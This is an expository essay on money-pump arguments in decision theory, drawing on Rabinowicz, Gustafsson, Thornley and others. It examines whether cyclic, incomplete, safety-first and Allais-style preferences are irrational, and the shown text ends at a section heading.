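In 1997 Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even on an agent who foresees it. The dean now repeats any offer the agent refuses, and leaves after three rounds. The agent's final position depends only on how many swaps she has made: A after none, C after one, B after two, and A again after three, minus $20 for each swap. She always prefers the position one swap further on, so she will certainly swap in the last round. She can foresee this in the second round, so she knows that refusing then would only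 leave her with one swap fewer at the end, and she swaps. The same reasoning applies in the first round. She makes all three swaps knowing that she will end up back at A and $60 poorer.

This pump relies on the strong assumption that the candidate would trust herself to choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. To decide in the first round, she must predict what she would do after refusing, and by her own reasoning refusing would be irrational. If she expects to make further mistakes after a first one, refusing in the first round may be right.

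*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) removes the weakness with a pump in which the choice reached by backward induction always ends the dealings. Gustafsson calls it the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate holds A. The dean has a list of three offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one.

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, at no charge.
3. Swap A for C, at no charge.

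She knows the list, and she again starts from the end:

- **Offer 3.** She can have C or keep A. She prefers C, so she would accept.
- **Offer 2.** If she accepts, she gets B. If she refuses, she gets C, because she would accept offer 3. She prefers B, so she would accept.
- **Offer 1.** If she accepts, she has A and is $20 poorer. If she refuses, she gets B, because she would accept offer 2. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays.

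She could have kept A without paying anything by refusing all three offers. If her preferences also stay the same when both options improve by the same small sum, Gustafsson can lengthen the list until she pays more than $1,000,000.

This time the argument doesn't assume that she trusts herself after a mistake. Suppose she could reach offer 3 without having chosen irrationally. She would then still trust her own judgment and would accept C. But then it was irrational to refuse B at offer 2, which contradicts the supposition. So any path to offer 3 includes an irrational refusal. Now suppose she could reach offer 2 without having chosen irrationally. Refusing B would then be the irrational refusal, so she would accept B. But then it was irrational to refuse offer 1, since she prefers A minus $20 to B. So she can only rationally pay at once.

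Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the appeal to foresight with dominance reasoning instead of backward induction. Rabinowicz notes that this argument covers fewer cases, because it applies only to an agent who has cyclic preferences over packages with several components and values those components separately.

### What the upfront pump assumes

Gustafsson lists what his argument needs. The main assumptions are these:

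- **A margin of preference.** Whoever prefers one option to another would pay some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to have it. Without this, the candidate could prefer A to B and still not part with a cent.
- **Backward induction**, at least at the points she can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- **Decision-tree separability.** What is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Earlier plans and lost opportunities make no difference.
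- **Unexploitability.** A rational agent who knows the whole set-up does not pay for what she could have kept for free by walking away from every offer.

He also relies on his principle that there is no luck in rationality, and the pump has to be possible in the first place.

Backward induction and separability imply that a rational candidate with these preferences would pay the $20, but unexploitability implies that no rational candidate would. Gustafsson concludes from this contradiction that no rational candidate has these preferences, though we could instead give up one of the assumptions.

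Separability is the assumption that people most often give up. Suppose the candidate planned to keep A, has refused the first two offers, and must now choose between A and C. Under separability her plan is irrelevant, so she should take C. Because she can foresee this, she could never have expected to carry out the plan. A resolute candidate sticks to the plan, refuses C, and keeps her contract and her $20. Gustafsson argues against every version of resolute choice he has found in the literature. His arguments matter most for people like the cautious chooser, who violates Independence, and come up again in the discussion of that case.

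### The loss as a practical cost

Suppose the candidate would pay. On one interpretation, the argument is that losing money is bad for her, so she should change her preferences to avoid it. Her reason to change them then depends on how much she stands to lose.

The reply "there are no exploiters about" is then a good one, because she loses nothing if she never meets anyone like the dean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books adds that an incoherent agent might even profit from bets. If someone reverses the direction of each bet in a Dutch book, she is certain to gain, and she would find those bets just as fair.

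Reversing the trades does not help the candidate. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) describes a case that we can adapt to her contracts. A dean offers to pay her $20 to swap A for B, another $20 to swap B for C, and another $20 to swap C for A, and he stops at the first refusal. Three swaps would bring her back to A with $60. But she values each new contract over $20 less than the one she would give up. She would refuse the last swap, so she would refuse the second, and so she refuses the first and gains nothing.

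Rabinowicz suggests that missing a sure gain may be as bad as accepting a sure loss. Gustafsson disagrees, because ordinary preferences can force an agent to miss a sure gain. An agent might be given an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the money she already has. She may stop whenever she likes and keep the total, but if she accepts every offer, she has to return it all and pay a penalty. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by accepting another offer. If missing a sure gain were a sign of irrationality, then preferring more money to less would be irrational. Accepting a sure loss is different, because she can avoid it even here. If rationality required her to accept every offer, she could foresee the penalty and would refuse the first one.

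The candidate could also refuse to trade. Against the original pump, with its three bribes, refusing at the right moment is enough. Against the upfront pump, a single refusal leaves her worse off. If she turns down the demand for $20, she is next offered B, which she will accept if she follows her preferences, and she likes B less than A minus $20. To keep A for free, she must refuse every offer, including C at a moment when she prefers C. She can do this if she is resolute or has a strict habit of never trading. If her only aim is to save money, these solutions are as good as changing her preferences and may be easier.

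Rabinowicz draws a similar conclusion about all arguments from losses over time. He distinguishes agents who decide on a whole series of offers together from agents who decide on each offer when it arrives, whom he calls disunified. An agent who decides on the whole series can see that refusing everything is better than accepting everything, so nobody can pump her. Only the disunified agent is exploitable, and foresight does not protect her. In his view, the argument therefore shows only that an agent who wants to decide on each offer when it arrives had better not have cyclic preferences.

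The condition holds for most people most of the time, because settling years of choices in advance takes a great deal of thought and more self-control than most of us have. So Rabinowicz's advice may be good, but like the advice to lock one's door, it depends on one's circumstances. Someone who never expects to meet the dean can keep her preferences without being irrational, just as someone who lives where nobody steals can leave the door unlocked.

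### The loss as a symptom

Gustafsson treats the loss as evidence against the candidate's preferences, not as a practical cost. One objection to his argument is that she does nothing wrong by paying the $20, because she cannot make her later self refuse B and C. Gustafsson agrees that her choice seems rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, since the circle in them is why she cannot keep A for free.

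This way of thinking about sure losses goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned in a 1926 essay that a cunning bettor could arrange bets that guarantee a loss for someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. Just before this, Ramsey says that such a person's choices would depend on how the options are presented to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Brian Skyrms with reading this as the deeper fault, which the bettor only dramatizes. The agent in the rain example, who pays $1.20 for a certain $1, values the same arrangement differently depending on whether she sees it as two bets or as one dollar. David Christensen tried to remove betting behaviour from the argument altogether. In his version, her beliefs are defective whether or not she ever bets, because they sanction each of the bets as fair although the bets cannot all be fair.

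Critics reply that a package can reasonably be worth less than its parts. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two of them for his bus fare. He would accept either of two $2 bets, but not both, because he might then have to walk home. He is not confused to refuse the pair. Rabinowicz makes the same point against Skyrms.

The candidate's choices also depend on how someone presents the options, though she has no packages to value. If she chooses between two contracts, and then between the one she picks and the third, she always ends up with the contract that was missing from the first pair. If she starts with A and B, she picks A, and then picks C over A. If she starts with B and C, she finishes with A, and if she starts with A and C, she finishes with B. No money changes hands and nobody is exploiting her.

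So it is not clear that the argument needs an exploiter. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes apparently thought he added very little to it. On Piper's (2014) reading in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, they considered the candidate irrational because no contract was her favourite, and added the bribes to make this obvious. Piper reports that Gustafsson went further in 2013, arguing that the dean does not need a series of offers. He could offer all three contracts at once, and whichever one the candidate took, she would prefer one of the others.

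Isaac Levi also bases his case against her preferences on the three-way choice, and he accepts only arguments about a single moment. Rabinowicz sets out Levi's reasoning. While the dean is pumping her, the candidate never chooses an option when a better one is available. At the first offer, she cannot choose "refuse this and everything that follows", because she can predict her later choices but cannot make them yet. Her loss is like a tax on her preferences. Changing them to avoid the tax would be sour grapes, which rationality does not require. But when all three contracts are on the desk, she has no acceptable option, and Levi thinks this makes her preferences irrational.

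Rabinowicz has two replies. The first supposes that the candidate could settle all her answers in advance but doesn't. She could then refuse everything, which would be better than what she does, so she is like someone who buys several bets at once without adding them up. Levi answered that her mistake would then be to ignore available options, which is irrational whatever her preferences are. Rabinowicz thinks this asks too much, because nobody considers every option. Neither view helps a critic of cyclic preferences. If Levi is right, the candidate deliberates badly, and if Rabinowicz is right, her loss shows only that her preferences are inconvenient for someone who deliberates that way.

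His second reply concerns the three-way choice. Levi assumes that if the candidate prefers another contract to each of the three, she cannot rationally choose any of them. But her preferences compare contracts in pairs, and Levy points out in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that the single-choice argument must also assume that these preferences imply a corresponding pattern of preference over all three options. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if the agent still finds some of the options worth choosing when she can have any of them, and *vicious* if she does not. Levi is right that the candidate cannot choose rationally among the three if her cycle is vicious, but if it is benign, she might consider all the contracts together and reasonably choose B, for example.

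Piper objects to the single choice for a different reason, arguing that if the candidate chooses only once, whatever she takes is what she most prefers, so her preferences cannot be circular. This holds only if preferences are nothing more than what choices reveal. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options in one's mind, and on that view the candidate can have circular preferences before she chooses anything.

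A critic of benign cycles does need the exploiter. The dean offers the contracts in pairs, so the candidate never uses her sensible judgment about all three, and the upfront pump works on her even if her cycle is benign. But the critic then has to assume that anyone exploitable in this way has irrational preferences, which is what the candidate questions when she says "so what?".

### A defence of cyclic preferences

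Circular preferences can come from reasonable comparisons as well as from carelessness, which makes the candidate harder to dismiss. Rabinowicz gives several examples. In one, which he takes from George Schumm, someone is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a blue and a green ball. She cares about the shades but cannot tell very similar ones apart.

| Comparison | Red balls | Blue balls | Green balls | She prefers |
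|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 and box 2 | look the same | nicer in box 2 | look the same | box 2 |
| Box 2 and box 3 | look the same | look the same | nicer in box 3 | box 3 |
| Box 3 and box 1 | nicer in box 1 | look the same | look the same | box 1 |

Each of her preferences has a good basis, because the box she prefers has a nicer ball of one colour and she can see no difference in the other two colours. Yet she prefers box 2 to box 1, box 3 to box 2, and box 1 to box 3.

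A critic might say that she can detect the hidden differences indirectly. The red balls in boxes 1 and 2 look the same side by side, but only the one in box 1 looks different from the one in box 3, so the balls in boxes 1 and 2 must differ. Gustafsson makes a similar point about cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar. But if she wants the ornaments for how they look, it is not obvious why she should care about a difference she can infer but not see.

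Rabinowicz concludes that we can evaluate a preference by whether it serves the agent well or by whether she has good grounds for it. The fact that she can be exploited shows only that the preference may serve her badly. If cyclic preferences are irrational, he says, someone has to show this another way.

He supports this with a case about belief. Suppose there is a 1/5 chance that someone will brainwash an agent tomorrow, leaving her only 50% confident of some hypothesis. She now thinks the hypothesis is 75% likely even if this happens. A bookie offers her two bets today. One costs $1 and pays $5 if the brainwashing happens. The other costs $15 and pays $20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if there is no brainwashing. Given her current beliefs, both bets are fair. If the brainwashing happens, the bookie will offer to buy back the second bet for $10, which she will then also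 consider fair.

- **No brainwashing:** she loses $1 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second.
- **Brainwashing:** she gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 when she sells back the second.

She loses $1 either way. Foreseeing the loss does not help her avoid it if the bookie will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today and adds a few cents to make each bet attractive. Yet she is surely right not to trust her brainwashed self.

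The brainwashing example shows that well-founded attitudes can lead to a sure loss over time. It is weaker as a defence of the candidate, and Rabinowicz admits that one may resist the comparison. The brainwashed agent loses because her beliefs change between the bets, whereas the candidate has the same cyclic preferences throughout. Gustafsson's argument concerns only agents like the candidate, so the example does not refute it.

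The same limit applies to another of Rabinowicz's examples. A wife prefers *y* to *x* and *x* to *z*, and her husband prefers *z* to *y*. They share their property, but each can trade it alone. A dealer gives the wife *y* in exchange for *x*, the husband *z* for *y*, and the wife *x* for *z*, charging a small fee each time. The couple loses money although neither spouse is irrational. But the preferences form a circle only when the spouses' preferences are combined. The ornaments are a better defence, because one person has all three preferences at once and has a good reason for each.

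### Why escaping a loss does not prove rationality

Even a perfect money-pump argument shows at most that exploitable agents are irrational. It does not show that agents whom nobody can exploit are rational, because they may be irrational in other ways.

Suppose the candidate makes it a rule to refuse every trade. She turns down the dean's three offers and keeps A without paying anything. No sequence of offers can now cost her money. But she still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If those preferences were irrational before she adopted the rule, they are still irrational, because the rule affects only what she does.

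The rule can also make a sensible person act foolishly. Imagine a second candidate whose preferences satisfy all four axioms. She holds A, and the dean offers her the same professorship at $6,000 with no bribe. She prefers the offer but refuses it because she never trades. She has turned down $1,000 a year that she wanted, but she has not paid for something she could have kept. Unlike the person facing the endless series of offers, who misses a gain wherever she stops, this candidate had a best option and declined it. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference, all things considered, but no money pump would reveal this fault in her.

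Similarly, a person with no opinions cannot have inconsistent ones, so nobody can sell her a Dutch book based on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether she is more rational than someone who forms an opinion on incomplete evidence and is less than fully confident in a logical truth.

An agent may also be safe because nobody could ever offer her the necessary trades. In an example that Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to going mountaineering. But if the only alternative to mountaineering is staying at home, she prefers mountaineering, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences do not form a circle if "home, when the only alternative was Rome" and "home, when the only alternative was mountaineering" are different outcomes. Now suppose that she also prefers mountaineering to "home, when the only alternative was Rome".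 This completes a circle, but nobody can pump her, because she can never face a choice between those two options. If mountaineering is on offer, Rome is not the only alternative to home.

Gustafsson argues that the upfront pump is still possible, so he does not conclude that her preferences are acceptable. In his view, she can reasonably care about whether she is a coward, but not about what the alternative was. The outcome she ranks above Rome is then "home, without being a coward", and someone could offer her a choice between that and mountaineering.

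## Agents with incomparable options or absolute priorities

The candidate with circular preferences can keep her contract for free only by refusing an offer that she prefers at the time. Two other kinds of agent can avoid sure losses without ever choosing against their preferences. One cannot compare some of her options, which violates Completeness. The other gives one thing, such as staying alive, absolute priority over another, such as money, which violates Continuity. A critic will therefore find it much harder to show that these agents are irrational by pointing to a loss.

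### Two careers

A graduate can join a law firm or become an orchestral clarinettist. After months of thought, she prefers neither career to the other. The firm then adds a $500 signing bonus. She prefers law with the bonus to law without it, but she is still undecided between law and music. If she had been indifferent between the two careers, the bonus would have made her prefer law. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument for the conclusion that she has a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them.

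The argument relies on Transitivity. If she were indifferent between law and the clarinet, and between the clarinet and law with the bonus, then by Transitivity she would be indifferent between law with the bonus and law without it, but she is not. We could instead say that she is indifferent in both comparisons but that her indifference is not transitive, like that of the coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra lump of sugar. This seems wrong, because the graduate can notice the extra $500.

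van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that the argument is one of three with the same conclusion, and they derive the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They add that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying ranking is complete. The graduate's case fits this. If she has a gap, she can reasonably take the clarinet or law with the bonus, and need only avoid law without it. If her ranking is complete, the same attitudes violate Transitivity.

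Gustafsson also mentions Sartre's example of a young man torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, and one from the economist Robert Aumann. Aumann imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when the lottery is very likely to give her coffee, but prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which she switches. Over a range of probabilities, she may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

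An agent can satisfy Completeness without having an opinion about everything. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if the agent compared them, and points out that a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. Someone who has never thought about the clarinet therefore need not violate the axiom. The graduate does violate it, because she has compared her options and reached no ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that Completeness was an appropriate idealization.

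### Two swaps and a policy

The gap in the graduate's preferences can cost her money. Suppose she holds the law offer, and a dealer lets her swap it for the clarinet. He then lets her swap the clarinet for the same law job minus $500. Neither swap goes against her preferences, since a $500 difference isn't enough to make her prefer either option. But if she makes both swaps, she ends up with the job she started with and $500 less.

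Gustafsson calls this a *non-forcing* money pump because her preferences permit each swap but do not require it. The dealer therefore cannot count on exploiting her. If she makes the first swap and refuses the second, he has only exchanged one job for another.

Thornley proposes a policy that would remove the danger: if you have turned down some option, never choose anything you like less than that option. Under this policy, the two swaps go as follows:

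- **Law for the clarinet.** She may accept or refuse. If she refuses, she keeps law and nothing is lost.
- **The clarinet for law minus $500.** She reaches this offer only by turning down law. She prefers law to law minus $500, so she refuses and keeps the clarinet.

The graduate ends up with law or the clarinet and has paid nothing. Her policy is less demanding than resoluteness is for the candidate with circular preferences. That candidate has to refuse a contract she prefers, while the graduate only has to refuse a job she does not prefer to the one she has.

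Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) defends agents like her formally. The basic idea needs only a short proof if we assume that

- she knows in advance every choice she will face,
- there are finitely many choices, each leading to sure outcomes, and
- her strict preferences are transitive, so that they contain no cycles.

Before she starts, the agent looks at all the outcomes she could reach. Because there are finitely many and her strict preferences have no cycles, there is at least one outcome to which she prefers no other. She picks one such outcome and aims for it. Each choice along the way can only remove options, so she never prefers anything she can still reach to her target. She never has to act against a preference, and she never ends up with something worse than an option she turned down.

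Chance complicates this policy. If the graduate gives up law for a gamble and loses, all her remaining options may be worse than law, and Thornley's policy as stated would forbid every one of them. But agents with complete preferences can lose gambles too, and losing doesn't show that they should not have gambled. The graduate can instead apply the policy to whole plans, choosing a plan only if she prefers no other available plan to it. If her preferences satisfy Independence, carrying out that plan will never require her to act against her preferences. If she preferred to do something else at some later point, then by Independence she would have preferred from the start a plan that included the change, but she preferred no other available plan to the one she chose.

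### Does the past matter?

The policy makes her choices depend on her history. Compare the graduate with a friend who has the same preferences and also holds a clarinet place, but who never had an offer from the law firm. Someone now offers each of them law minus $500. They have the same options, but the friend may accept, whereas the graduate must refuse because she once turned down something better.

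This violates decision-tree separability, which the upfront pump also relied on. Gustafsson thinks the lost law offer, like a sunk cost, should not influence the graduate because it is no longer available. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that he seems to assume an agent with no memory, who cannot use the obvious strategy of looking at the whole tree. But separability allows the graduate to remember everything, as long as her memories make no difference to what it is rational for her to do.

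The graduate can answer the charge of honoring sunk costs better than most people who face it. Someone who sits through a dull play because the ticket was expensive does what she would otherwise prefer not to do. The graduate has no preference between the clarinet and law minus $500, so she needs some other way to choose. She could toss a coin, but basing the choice on what she turned down is at least as sensible and, unlike the coin, keeps her from losing $500.

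### A pump that requires caution

Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first swap. Taking both swaps is irrational, he says, because it leaves her with a worse version of what she had. If her beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two choices must then be irrational, since otherwise nothing at any moment could steer her away from the loss. It cannot be the second, because by then she can no longer have law, and she does not prefer the clarinet to law minus $500. The first swap must therefore be irrational, even if she goes on to keep the clarinet, because whether a choice is rational now cannot depend on what she will in fact do later.

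More generally, Gustafsson thinks that she should not move on to a later choice if this could lead, without further irrationality, to something worse than she can have now and could not lead to anything she likes better. This protects her from the two swaps, but it exposes her to what he calls the Precaution Money Pump. She holds the law offer, and the dealer makes the following proposals, leaving as soon as she accepts one:

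1. Pay $500 and keep law.
2. Pay $1,000 and keep law.
3. Swap law for the clarinet, at no charge.
4. Swap law for the clarinet and pay $500.

She knows the list in advance and starts from the end, as in the upfront pump:

- **Proposal 4.** She has no preference between law and the clarinet minus $500, so she might do either.
- **Proposal 3.** If she accepts, she gets the clarinet. If she refuses, she might end up with the clarinet minus $500, which is worse, or with law, which she does not prefer. Caution requires her to accept.
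- **Proposal 2.** If she accepts, she has law minus $1,000. If she refuses, she will get the clarinet. She has no preference, so she might do either.
- **Proposal 1.** If she accepts, she has law minus $500. If she refuses, she might end up with law minus $1,000, which is worse, or with the clarinet, which she does not prefer. Caution requires her to pay.

She pays $500 for a job that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson concludes that her preferences are irrational. As with cyclic preferences, he can make the argument without assuming that she would trust herself after an irrational choice.

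Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. Suppose the agent refuses the first proposal. She has now turned down law minus $500, so she will refuse law minus $1,000 at the second. At the third, she may take the clarinet. If she refuses it, she will also refuse the clarinet minus $500 at the fourth, and she keeps law. She pays nothing either way, and since she knows this beforehand, she has no reason to pay $500 at the first proposal.

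The graduate can deny several of Gustafsson's premises. One is that if an agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice. Rabinowicz offered a counterexample. Suppose that the graduate is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts the clarinet first, then law, then law minus $500. The other puts law first, then law minus $500, then the clarinet. Swapping law for the clarinet is reasonable on the first ranking, and swapping the clarinet for law minus $500 is reasonable on the second, but making both swaps is worse than keeping law on both rankings. Gustafsson replies that the example treats each choice in isolation, and that even in an amended version, the irrationality of the series never guides her away from completing it. But if she may take her past choices into account, it can guide her at the second swap, when she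 remembers that she gave up law.

The argument therefore depends on separability, the premise she has most reason to deny. Suppose she swaps law for the clarinet, knowing that she will refuse the second swap because she always follows Thornley's policy. She then refuses it and spends a happy life in the orchestra. Given separability, Gustafsson has to say that her first swap was irrational, and he accepts that being certain of her later choice makes no difference. Yet she lost nothing and never risked losing anything. Gustafsson defends separability in his case against resolute choice, but his critics need not accept that whole case to think that the past may settle a choice that preference leaves open.

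Caution also doesn't help in a variant that he takes from Peter Hammond. The graduate first picks which of two choices she will face later. One is between law and the clarinet minus $500, and the other is between the clarinet and law minus $500. Whichever she picks, she might end up with a career minus $500 when she could have had the same career without losing the $500 by picking the other choice. Remembering what she passed up solves this problem as easily as the others.

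### Does she become complete?

Another objection is that the policy turns her into an agent with complete preferences. Once she has swapped law for the clarinet, she refuses law minus $500, just as she would if she preferred the clarinet.

This is a fair description of her behaviour within a single decision problem with sure outcomes. She chooses an option and prefers no other available option to it. Some complete ranking therefore agrees with all her preferences and puts that option at the top, so someone who saw only her choices could not tell that her preferences were incomplete.

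An agent's choices in separate problems may reveal that she finds two options incomparable. On Monday, she picks law over the clarinet plus $500. On Tuesday, she picks the clarinet over law plus $500. If she always likes an extra $500, no complete and transitive ranking fits both choices. Monday's choice would make law at least as good as the clarinet plus $500, and therefore better than the clarinet alone. Tuesday's choice would make the clarinet at least as good as law plus $500, and therefore better than law alone, so law would be better than itself.

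Whether she can make both choices depends on how many of her past choices her policy takes into account. If she treats Monday and Tuesday as one problem, she may not choose the clarinet without the bonus, because she has already turned down the clarinet with it. If she starts afresh on Tuesday, she may choose it, but then a dealer can make the first swap on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can be safe over her whole life only if she treats it all as one problem, and then her choices will look increasingly like those of someone with a complete ranking.

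This concession is smaller than it seems, because she still had no ranking before she began and could have gone either way. A critic who cares only about outward behaviour has no complaint left. But if the criticism was that her preferences are irrational, her ability to act as though she had different ones does not support it.

### What she might gain by filling the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell give the graduate a more practical reason to change, arguing in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in her preferences can gain by committing herself to fill them. We can picture such an agent as a committee whose members must all agree before she exchanges what she has for something else. One member of the graduate's committee might care about pay and the other about music.

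Suppose that a coin toss will send her to the law firm or to the orchestra. At the firm, she will be able to move to shorter hours, losing a little pay but gaining a lot of time to play. In the orchestra, she will be able to take on advertising work, losing a little music but gaining a lot of pay. The members value the two changes as follows:

| Change | Pay member | Music member |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours at the firm | −1 | +3 |
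| Advertising work in the orchestra | +3 | −1 |

If the committee waits for the coin to land, one member vetoes whichever change comes up, and nothing changes. If it commits her beforehand to accept either change, each member expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, so both vote for the commitment. From then on, she acts as if she preferred shorter hours to her old job and advertising work to pure music, although she previously had no preference between the options in either pair.

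The gain is real, and the graduate can hardly object that she is unable to commit herself, because her defence against the dealer depends on following a policy. But she can get the gain by choosing a whole plan in advance, without filling the gaps in her preferences. She prefers "accept either change" to "accept neither", so the rule for plans already excludes accepting neither. The rule still allows her to accept only the shorter hours, or only the advertising work, and the argument does not determine how much music a given amount of pay is worth. She benefits only if she looks ahead and expects opportunities of this kind. Someone who always sticks with what she has and never considers two decisions together will miss gains that everyone on her committee wants.

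### An argument without trades

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) attacks a related kind of gap without using trades or policies. It concerns which outcomes are *better*, as opposed to which ones someone prefers. Suppose that nobody can say which of two lives, *a* and *b*, is better for the person who lives it, and that *a*⁺ is slightly better than *a*. A fair coin decides which lives two people will have:

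| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | both have *a* | both have *b* |
| Second lottery | one has *a*⁺, the other *b* | the first has *b*, the other *a* |

Each possible result of the second lottery seems incomparable with each possible result of the first, because in every such pair at least one person has *a* or *a*⁺ in one result and *b* in the other. So neither lottery seems better.

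But the second lottery is better for the first person, because it gives her an even chance of *a*⁺ or *b* instead of an even chance of *a* or *b*. The other person has an even chance of *a* or *b* in both lotteries. If a lottery that is better for one person and just as good for everyone else is better overall, then the second lottery is better overall.

A defender of gaps has to give something up here, and the easiest thing to give up is the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. This principle is obviously true when all outcomes are comparable, so we usually don't need to question it. When they are not, one lottery can offer someone better prospects than another even though, once the coin has landed, nobody could say that its result is better than what the other would have given.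 This is strange, but it gives the graduate no reason to think that her two careers must be comparable.

If preferential gaps are rationally permissible, Gustafsson's case for the other axioms weakens too. His argument for Transitivity relies on Completeness, his argument for Independence relies on both, and his argument for Continuity relies on all three. His argument against circular preferences does not rely on any of these axioms.

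### Absolute priorities

A safety-first agent will accept no added risk of death for any sum of money. Given two lotteries, she prefers the one with the lower chance of death. She compares the expected value of the money only if those chances are exactly equal.

Let X be living with an extra $1M, Y living with no extra money, and Z death. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Continuity requires her to prefer some mix of X and Z to Y, but every such mix includes some chance of death, so she prefers Y to all of them. No utility function fits her. If we set u(Z) = 0 and u(Y) = 1, then u(X) must be 1 + g for some positive g. A mix with a chance ε of death then has an expected utility of

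(1 − ε)(1 + g),

which is greater than 1 whenever ε is small enough. Expected utility theory would have her take the risk.

She satisfies the other three axioms. Her preferences are complete and transitive because she ranks all lotteries by two numbers, first by the chance of death and then by the expected sum of money. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which has the higher chance of death. If their chances of death were equal, they stay equal, and the order of the expected sums stays the same.

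For this reason, no strict money pump can work on her if she looks ahead. She can rank all the plans open to her and carry out the best one, because Independence ensures that the rest of that plan remains best at every later point. Paying for something she could have kept for free would be a worse plan, since it would leave her with the same chance of death and less money. She doesn't escape the pump through unwillingness to pay, since her preferences have the margin that the upfront pump assumed, and she would give up a great deal to lower her risk of death.

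Gustafsson therefore claims only to have *almost* a money pump for Continuity. Suppose that the safety-first agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of having swallowed a fatal poison, and a dealer offers her the antidote for everything she owns. She accepts, and in all but one of a billion cases she gives up her fortune when she would have lived anyway. The dealer could do the same with any smaller chance above zero. But she always gets a slightly lower risk of death for her money, and this is what she cares about most. If the chance were zero, she would keep her money. So the dealer can make it as close to certain as he likes that she pays for an antidote she didn't need, but he can't exploit her for a sure loss.

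The remaining objection is that her choices are extreme. She would not cross a quiet street to collect $1M if crossing were even slightly more dangerous than staying where she was. Since two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk, money would hardly ever affect what she does, though she claims to care about it. Many people say that no sum could make them risk their lives, yet they drive to work every day for a wage. They either do not have her preferences or constantly act against them.

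Giving absolute priority to something good has equally strange results. Suppose someone ranks any chance of eternal life, however small, above any amount of ordinary happiness. A stranger promises her eternal life in return for her savings. She is almost certain he is lying, but she will pay him if she thinks doing so raises her chances at all, unless she thinks she could raise them more by using the money another way.

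These results make both agents look unreasonable, but the criticism is about how much a life or a fortune is worth, not whether their attitudes are consistent. The safety-first agent has a complete and transitive ranking, keeps to her plans, and never pays for what she could have for free. If she doesn't care that she violates Continuity, her critic can reply that she values money too little compared with tiny risks, but he cannot show that she fails by her own standards.

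She might try to become more reasonable by ignoring very small risks. Suppose she disregards any chance of death up to one in a million. She would then turn down $1,000 for a two-in-a-million risk of death. But if a fair coin decided whether she took this offer or nothing changed, her overall risk would be only one in a million. She would ignore that risk and accept the coin toss for an even chance of $1,000. So she prefers no change to the offer, but prefers a coin toss between the two to no change, which violates Independence. Unless she looks ahead, she will agree to the toss and then, if it gives her the offer, pay to get out of it.

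## Agents whose attitude to risk violates the independence axiom

An agent who ignores small risks violates Independence as a side effect of trying to be sensible about money, but the cautious chooser violates it because of her attitude to risk. She wants to avoid ending up with nothing, and this matters more to her when she could have a million for certain. Her preferences can satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Continuity, so a critic has to object to her attitude to risk itself.

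### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to Independence in 1953. Imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| 11% chance of $1M | $1M | $1M | nothing |
| 10% chance of $5M | nothing | $5M | nothing |

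Many people prefer the certain million to the gamble, but prefer the 10% chance of $5M to the 11% chance of $1M. No utility function allows both preferences. With u(0) = 0, the first requires 0.11 · u(1M) > 0.10 · u(5M), and the second requires the reverse inequality. The options in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where the second pair offers the same choice as the first. The independence axiom requires an agent to ignore the other 89 tickets, because both options in a pair give the same prize on them.

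*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the shared prize should matter. When it is a million, the first option guarantees a million, and choosing the gamble gives up that guarantee by raising the chance of getting nothing from 0 to 1%. When the shared prize is nothing, neither option guarantees any money, and choosing the 10% chance of $5M only raises the chance of getting nothing from 89% to 90%. On this view, a sensible person looks at the whole spread of results before she chooses, and the spreads in the two cases are very different.

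The usual reply is that only one ticket will be drawn, so if it is ticket 1, the million on tickets 12 to 100 does not help the agent. The essay is vulnerable to this reply when it compares the shared prize to a safety net and says that an agent can reasonably take more risk if the shared prize is ten million euros than if it is five. She would get the ten million *instead of* playing the gamble, so it could not help her if she played and lost.

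But a defender of the Allais choices can grant that only one ticket can be drawn and still care, before the draw, about how good and bad results are spread over all the tickets. She does not have to appeal to regret, which would change the description of the outcomes. Suppose that the money goes to a charity and she never learns which ticket was drawn. She might still want to guarantee the charity a million when she can, but try for five million when it will probably get nothing either way.

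### Giving more weight to the worse results

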